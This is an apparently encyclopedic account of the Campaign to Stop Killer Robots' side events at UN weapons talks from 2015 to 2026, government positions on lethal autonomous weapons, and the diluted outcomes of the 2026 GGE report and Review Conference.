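*Time for Swift Action* (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2015) lists four speakers for the event of the same name on Monday 13 April: Williams, Docherty, Wareham and Thomas Nash of Article 36. Ayman Sorour, who ran an Egyptian disarmament NGO, was to moderate. They planned to explain why existing law needed strengthening, how meaningful human control could serve as a starting point, and why governments needed national policies. Williams rejected the idea that the weapons were inevitable, saying that people could and must make this decision and that "it is not too late" (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, *Second multilateral meeting opens*, 2015).

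Docherty brought *Mind the Gap*, a 38-page report on the accountability gap from Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic. The report argued that holding anyone liable would be difficult in civil as well as criminal law. The invitation went further and called the obstacles to holding a commander, operator, programmer or manufacturer accountable "insurmountable". That is too strong for civil law, because a legislature could make a manufacturer or the state pay compensation without proof of fault. The gap in criminal liability is harder to close this way. Docherty had argued in 2014 that a gap in accountability would weaken deterrence, and compensation alone might not restore that deterrence. Human Rights Watch mentioned the report and the lunchtime side event in its plenary statement the same day.

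Nash's paper, *Killing by Machine*, set out Article 36's case for new law requiring meaningful human control over every individual attack. On Tuesday afternoon Maya Brehm, also of Article 36, discussed the concept as an invited expert in the official session. Brehm, Docherty and Roff addressed the plenary that week in a personal capacity. The Campaign had given the German chair an eight-page list of women experts beforehand, and 10 of the 30 official presenters were women.

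On Tuesday the Campaign held an event on ethics, titled "Listen to the dictates of the public conscience". Peter Asaro, a philosopher from ICRAC, appeared with two speakers from robotics. Ryan Gariepy was the chief technology officer of Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian firm that had pledged in August 2014 not to make weaponised robots that remove people from the loop. The Campaign called it the first company to endorse a ban. Clearpath's customers included the Canadian and American defence departments, so it was hard to dismiss Gariepy as hostile to the military or ignorant of the technology. AJung Moon, a doctoral student who co-founded the Open Roboethics initiative, was to present opinion surveys on autonomous weapons. Neither the invitation nor Wareham's report on the meeting gives the results.

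Friday's event, "Fully autonomous weapons are not 'inevitable'", fell on the day governments discussed what to do next. Goose, Sharkey, Acheson and Paul Hannon of Mines Action Canada planned to review the week's points of agreement and the precedent of the blinding-laser ban, then discuss how to pursue a treaty through the CCW, the Human Rights Council and other bodies. Goose could speak from experience about the laser ban because Human Rights Watch had worked for it. The United Nations' *CCW Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015) confirms the Campaign's slot from 1 p.m. to 3 p.m.

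Two other papers covered subjects that received less time at the events. Amnesty International distributed a 30-page paper on human rights law, and ICRAC distributed a leaflet listing ten ways the weapons could endanger global security.

The meeting had no webcast, which made journalists more important. The Campaign briefed UN correspondents on the opening day, and its members posted running accounts on Twitter. Wareham counted at least 100 articles, broadcasts and related items, in countries from Argentina to Venezuela. She also noted that *The New York Times*, the Associated Press and Reuters had published nothing, and that there was no coverage in Japan, unlike in 2014. Much of the publicity came from reports released before the talks. *The Guardian* covered *Mind the Gap* on 9 April, for example, and Human Rights Watch issued its press release in nine translations.

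### Outside experts and independent accounts, 2018–2019

Digital Watch, a digital policy observatory that is not part of the Campaign, summarized three later events. The summaries are short and omit attendance figures, but they include what people said and show that the Campaign was inviting speakers from further outside its own ranks.

The event on 9 April 2018 dealt with definitions. Allison Pytlak of Reaching Critical Will warned that experts were talking past one another, citing "cyber-attack", which had more than 15 working definitions. Richard Moyes of Article 36 said "lethal autonomous weapons systems" could mean either a broad category that includes some unacceptable weapons or only the unacceptable part of a wider category, according to Digital Watch's *Defining lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)* (2018). He thought the word "lethal" mattered less than how a weapon chose and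 engaged its targets. The Campaign later widened its own definition towards the broad category.

The most unusual panellist was the chair of the Norwegian Council on Ethics, which advises on the investments of Norway's government pension fund. Its guidelines exclude companies whose weapons violate fundamental humanitarian principles in normal use. He said autonomous weapons were uncharted territory, and that the council was asking whether a system could recognise civilians and injured people and who would be responsible for violations. He suggested that investors might set policy before the CCW agreed on one. Most of the audience's questions were about his position as an investor.

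At another event that month, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security spoke on human judgement in war. Scharre had helped write the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, and his think tank had cautioned the CCW in 2015 against drawing blanket conclusions from current technology. He noted that technical experts in 2014 had not expected machines to be good at recognising objects, but that machines now were. He therefore asked which decisions people should keep even if they had all the technology they could imagine. His answer began from the laws of war, which bind people and do not treat machines as legal agents, according to Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems* (2018). This argument does not depend on the limits of current software, which may change.

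Sharkey discussed the psychology of people who supervise weapons. Deliberate thought takes time and effort, he said, and people easily slip into automatic judgements. He preferred that a person take part in selecting the target. If a program offers several targets, its operator tends to assume that one of them must be right. If it offers one for approval, the operator does not look for contrary evidence, and having only a short time to veto an attack makes matters worse. At the extreme, nobody has control. Psychologists call deference to machines "automation bias" and have studied it in fields such as aviation, though Digital Watch mentions no tests on weapons crews. Sharkey's analysis also applies to systems that only recommend targets, whose use in Gaza the Campaign criticised six years later.

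In March 2019 Wareham moderated an event on public views of the weapons. Thompson Chengeta of ICRAC matched four stages of human decision-making to different kinds of responsibility: a company's for production, a state's for use, a commander's for deployment and an individual's for targeting. This scheme gives courts more possible defendants than *Mind the Gap* suggested, but only if people make real decisions at each stage. Digital Watch's *Public views on fully autonomous weapons* (2019) contains no polling figures, though the Campaign cited a European poll in its plenary statement that November.

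Liz O'Sullivan, an activist, focused on how the software can fail. Algorithms reproduce biases in their training data, she said, and incomplete data might leave a system unable to recognise disabled people. Engineers cannot always explain a machine's choice, which makes accountability harder. She also doubted that a machine would ever understand that a soldier was surrendering, a harder task than the object recognition Scharre had described. Her claim that autonomous weapons are weapons of mass destruction is more contentious, because the term normally refers to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

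### Diplomats and investors on the panel, 2025–2026

Other organisations also hold side events. In March 2025 SIPRI held one on bias (SIPRI 2025), a subject O'Sullivan had raised for the Campaign six years earlier. The listed speakers were from the ICRC, Panama, Pakistan and the United Kingdom (UNODA 2025). In May 2025 Stop Killer Robots hosted an event in New York, outside the CCW, on human rights and "digital decision-making", where panellists discussed another report by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic.

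The Campaign announced three events for the 2026 sessions in Geneva. The flyer for Stop Killer Robots' *Inflection Point at the CCW* (2026) lists a 4 March panel made up entirely of diplomats, from Austria, Pakistan and Brazil, moderated by the Campaign's Isabelle Jones. In 2014 campaigners had used lunchtime events to explain an unfamiliar subject to governments. Now officials were to discuss what the GGE had achieved and how the Review Conference could use it, and the Campaign was to launch a paper of recommendations. Governments may find advice from another government more persuasive than advice from an NGO. But all three countries favoured a treaty, so the panel lacked the kind of disagreement that Arkin had brought to the official session.

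On 31 August the Campaign held an event on the humanitarian and human rights concerns that it thought the GGE's text left out. UNODA (2026) lists it alongside a series of breakfast workshops by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, where delegates applied existing law to battlefield scenarios. Governments on either side of the treaty debate could use the workshops, whereas the Campaign subtitled its event "Key issues for future multilateral negotiations".

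Two days later it held a conversation with investors, returning to a subject that had interested the audience in 2018. The Campaign and its partner Etica Funds have also asked financial institutions to sign a statement calling for treaty negotiations. Within about six weeks, 21 institutions with over $157 billion in assets had signed, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Investor Statement on Autonomous Weapons launched at ICCR Conference in New York*. By comparison, the Norwegian pension fund alone holds well over a trillion dollars.

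## How did governments respond?

By the Campaign's count, about two-thirds of the world's governments have spoken in favour of a binding treaty at some point, but CCW states have never given any group a mandate to negotiate one. Many governments accepted the Campaign's idea of human control early because it committed them to very little.

### Agreement on human control in 2014

At the first expert meeting, five states backed a ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. Many more said that people should keep meaningful control over targeting and attacks. Wareham names ten of them, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, and calls human control the main point of common ground. Support for human control did not always mean support for binding rules, which the United Kingdom later resisted.

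India and the United States were more hesitant about the term "meaningful human control". The American delegation used the Pentagon's phrase, "appropriate" levels of human judgement, and applied it to the whole process of developing and using a weapon. Under that standard, the right amount of judgement can vary with the weapon, and people can exercise much of it long before an attack. The Campaign, however, came to want human control over each attack.

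Definitions also made agreement easy, because most delegations were talking about weapons that nobody had yet built. France excluded existing automated and remotely controlled systems, and said autonomy implied unpredictable actions and no human supervision. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so a government could oppose it without giving up anything it was developing. No country argued strongly for autonomous weapons, although the Czech Republic and Israel discussed why they might be desirable.

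### What the CCW decided

A decision in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) created the GGE. The table compares the main decisions since then with what the Campaign wanted at the time.

| Date | Decision | What the Campaign wanted |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Create the GGE, with no mandate to negotiate | A negotiating mandate |
| November 2017 | Renew the GGE for 2018, with ten days of talks | A negotiating mandate by the end of 2018 and a protocol by the end of 2019 |
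| November 2019 | Endorse 11 non-binding guiding principles and continue the GGE | Negotiations, in the CCW or elsewhere |
| December 2021 | Have the GGE consider proposals and work out "possible measures" | A start to treaty negotiations |
| November 2023 | Have the GGE formulate elements of an instrument of unspecified nature | Negotiations on a binding instrument |
| September 2026 (GGE) | Adopt a report containing those elements | A stronger text, with a prohibition on systems that target people |
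| November 2026 | Work out an instrument by 2028, with its legal force undecided | A mandate to negotiate a protocol within one year |

The guiding principles of 2019 confirm that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that people cannot pass accountability to machines. Under the principles, states should also consider the risk of hacking and of terrorists acquiring the weapons. The principles prohibit nothing, and on human control they provide only that interaction between people and machines should ensure lawful use, without specifying its form. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, an undated page whose details fit the 2019 talks, blames the two countries for objecting to references to human control. Reaching Critical Will is part of the Campaign, but the vague wording of the principles is consistent with its account.

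Over the following years governments moved closer to drafting a treaty without agreeing to draft one. The December 2021 decision required the GGE to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", with the CCW's existing protocols as one example to take into account (United Nations, 2022). Two years later the group's task was to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument (United Nations, 2025). In 2026 the task moved from elements to the instrument itself. A government that opposed a treaty could accept each step because none required the result to be binding.

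### The case against a treaty

In 2014 the United States told delegates that "weapons systems don't make decisions". It said that people set the criteria for an attack and the machine compares what it detects with those criteria. It also argued that unmanned systems can reduce harm to civilians. If weapons systems don't make decisions, responsibility stays with the people who set the criteria, and the accountability gap that worries the Campaign is much smaller.

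The Campaign could accept this description of the machine and still object, because someone who tells a weapon to attack any vehicle of a certain type may not know which vehicle it will hit, when, or who will be standing nearby. The disagreement is about whether setting criteria in advance gives a person enough control. That probably depends on how large an area the weapon searches, how long it operates and what else is in that area.

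US administrations of both parties have preferred voluntary rules. In 2023, under President Biden, the United States brought a plan for voluntary self-restraint to Geneva, weeks after 33 countries of the Americas called for a binding instrument, according to Breaking Defense (2023). In its paper for the November 2026 Review Conference, the United States argued that non-binding rules adapt faster to new technology and that nobody had shown a need for new limits.

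The argument that voluntary rules can be adopted faster than a treaty has some merit, since the CCW has not added a protocol since 2003. But a government can also loosen a voluntary rule quickly. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The existing version, from 2023, requires human judgement in checking such weapons.

The claim that nobody has shown a need for new limits is harder to answer with evidence from the battlefield. Campaigners say armies have already used autonomous weapons in Ukraine and Gaza, but NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) describes the AI-assisted weapons used in both places as still under remote human control. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, activists cite a few cases of drones striking independently,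 but no widespread use. So there is little proof so far of harm that only new law could have prevented. The Campaign answers that governments should act before armies come to depend on the weapons, because a ban would be much harder to achieve after that.

Russia has also maintained that existing law is enough. In 2017 it complained that the main problem in the debate was the lack of working examples, an objection that has since weakened. Its 2019 working paper made a more lasting argument, that automation can aim weapons more accurately and reduce errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state. Israel has told the CCW that autonomy might improve compliance with the laws of war, and has asked governments to keep an open mind about future systems. Ronald Arkin made similar arguments in the 2014 debate.

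India has been concerned partly about inequality between states. In 2014 it said that new controls should not widen the technology gap between countries, or encourage governments to use force because they expect fewer casualties. The Campaign has raised a similar concern about the use of force. India chaired the GGE's first sessions and wants the subject to stay in the CCW, where India can block a decision.

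China's position is harder to classify. In April 2018 it said it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, and the Campaign added it to its list of supporters with a note that the ban would not cover development or production. China's working paper that month defined the weapons so narrowly that the ban would have had little effect. To meet the definition, a weapon had to be, among other things, impossible to stop once started and able to learn to exceed what people expected of it. In 2022 China proposed separating "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which states would prohibit, from "acceptable" ones. The treaty the Campaign now wants has the same structure but would divide the weapons very differently.

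Treaty supporters answer the argument that machines might save civilians partly by doubting the technology and partly by objecting on moral grounds. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, made the moral objection in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), saying that an algorithm that determines who lives or dies is "not something that you can fix with better technology". She also said that the commander remains accountable for the use of force, which the United States accepts. The United States concludes that existing law already covers the matter, whereas the ICRC wants new rules to keep the weapon under the commander's control.

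### The GGE report of September 2026

By the end of 2025 the GGE had provisionally agreed on several passages, but none would be final until the whole text was agreed. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapons system as a combination of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. This description is broader than France's idea of such a system in 2014, because it does not require the system to behave unpredictably.

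Before the last session, the ICRC welcomed the draft report in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) and found that it reflected areas where governments had converged. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form, and warned that anything less would undo the progress made.

Governments adopted less than the campaign had sought. The United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement that people review targets selected by AI, according to a *Washington Post* investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Tan's fuller summary for the Chinese state agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), also lists the removal of a provision on ethical considerations and a requirement that systems work predictably and reliably.

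The changes came on the last day, in a closed meeting without UN cameras or civil society observers. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. The *Post* based its account on three people with knowledge of the talks and on documents it had seen. It also pointed out that the Pentagon's 2023 directive contained provisions similar to some of those deleted. American negotiators had therefore opposed safeguards similar to their own military's existing policy, even though the international text had no legal force.

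The chair of the GGE told a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that the group had adopted the report by consensus on Friday 4 September, according to the United Nations transcript. The Dutch foreign minister, whose country had chaired the talks, announced the agreement on 5 September. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) reports that Nicole van Rooijen of the Campaign accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

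Human Rights Watch accepted the final text as a basis for negotiations, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier warning but made tactical sense. Rejecting the report would have helped the governments that wanted no negotiations, and negotiators could have restored the missing safeguards later.

Governments agreed to the report despite having different aims. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye called the elements a solid basis for future work shortly before the report's adoption, and tied its consent to its own understanding of them. Two months later, European diplomats listed Türkiye among the states resisting binding rules.

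### What the counts of supporters measure

Automated Decision Research monitors governments' positions for the Campaign. Its *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 130 states have expressed general support for a legally binding instrument since the monitoring began. It also gives a narrower count of 76 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, some of which had not explicitly said that the result should be binding.

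The narrower figure rose from 46 states at the end of 2025 to 72 after the March 2026 session and 76 in September. Seventy of the 76 are parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. But the states were commenting on drafts under discussion between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, before the late deletions. The figure is therefore good evidence of support for negotiations but weaker evidence of support for the final text.

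Support was also lower among the most active states. Of the 26 that spoke most often in March 2026, 13 supported a legal instrument, 8 did not and 5 had declared no position. Russia spoke most frequently. Many of the 130 supporters took little part in the detailed drafting, where opponents had the most opportunity to change the text.

Halfway through the Review Conference, the Campaign published a third figure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The news site The Science Diplomat described the 98 more cautiously, as states that supported a binding protocol or were open to one. A government that is only open to a binding protocol may also accept a voluntary one, so the headline probably overstates how many states would have insisted on a treaty.

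In 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. This is the largest count of government support, and it comes from a formal vote rather than the Campaign's reading of speeches. However, it measures support for the resolution, which does not oblige states to join a treaty. The United States, for example, voted for the first such resolution in 2023 while opposing a treaty.

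### The Review Conference of November 2026

On 22 October, 50 states, including Ireland, Brazil, France and Germany, called for a strict negotiating mandate. The Irish-led plan would have created an expert group to negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year. The United Kingdom did not join the call, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which draws on *The Guardian*. The ICRC also wanted binding rules within a year, with the support of UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Pope Leo.

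Russia objected to the agenda when the conference opened on 16 November, and the talks went ahead informally. The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama instead wanted governments to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

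The treaty's supporters disagreed over the deadline. Løvold reports that about a dozen states backed the one-year limit, while a clear majority supported a slower plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany spoke of an "international instrument". Stanciuc, citing *Politico*, reports that two EU diplomats said the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel resisted binding rules. Russia, which also opposed a treaty, was the most obstructive delegation.

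Most of what outsiders know about the drafting comes from Løvold of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. By Thursday evening, he writes, all the main parts of the 2028 proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording governments have not agreed. "Consider and formulate", the phrase from 2023, had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Another disputed sentence suggested that the document would mainly clarify existing law and add new rules only where necessary.

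On Friday afternoon the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term that puzzled delegates because the CCW is itself a framework. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports that Russia kept raising objections and asking for small amendments, while Russian and American delegates gathered around the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoeni. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, urged a compromise, saying, "We cannot leave the table with empty hands." The GGE's mandate was ending, so if the conference decided nothing, the CCW would have no group working on the subject.

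The treaty's supporters then made concessions in stages. They accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions, at first on the presumption that it would become a protocol, and later dropped that presumption. Under the text at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, governments would still "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing him to agree to any negotiations. By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

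Negotiators announced at 4:30 a.m. that governments would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and that an expert group would report in 2028. The instrument may be binding or voluntary.

Løvold says this gives Russia and the United States a veto over any future move towards binding rules in the CCW. They would have had one under the stronger versions too, because governments would still have needed consensus to adopt a protocol. But the treaty's supporters lost an agreed aim. A state can now refuse a binding text without going back on its own commitment, which it could not have done if governments had accepted a mandate to negotiate a protocol. The supporters did avoid the American five-year timetable and its restriction to non-binding guidelines.

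Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that it could be viewed positively or negatively. Guterres had wanted governments to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The ICRC said it regretted the decision and repeated its appeal for a treaty. The Campaign complained of a "watered-down mandate", and van Rooijen said that delaying a binding instrument put civilians at risk while armies were already deploying the technology.
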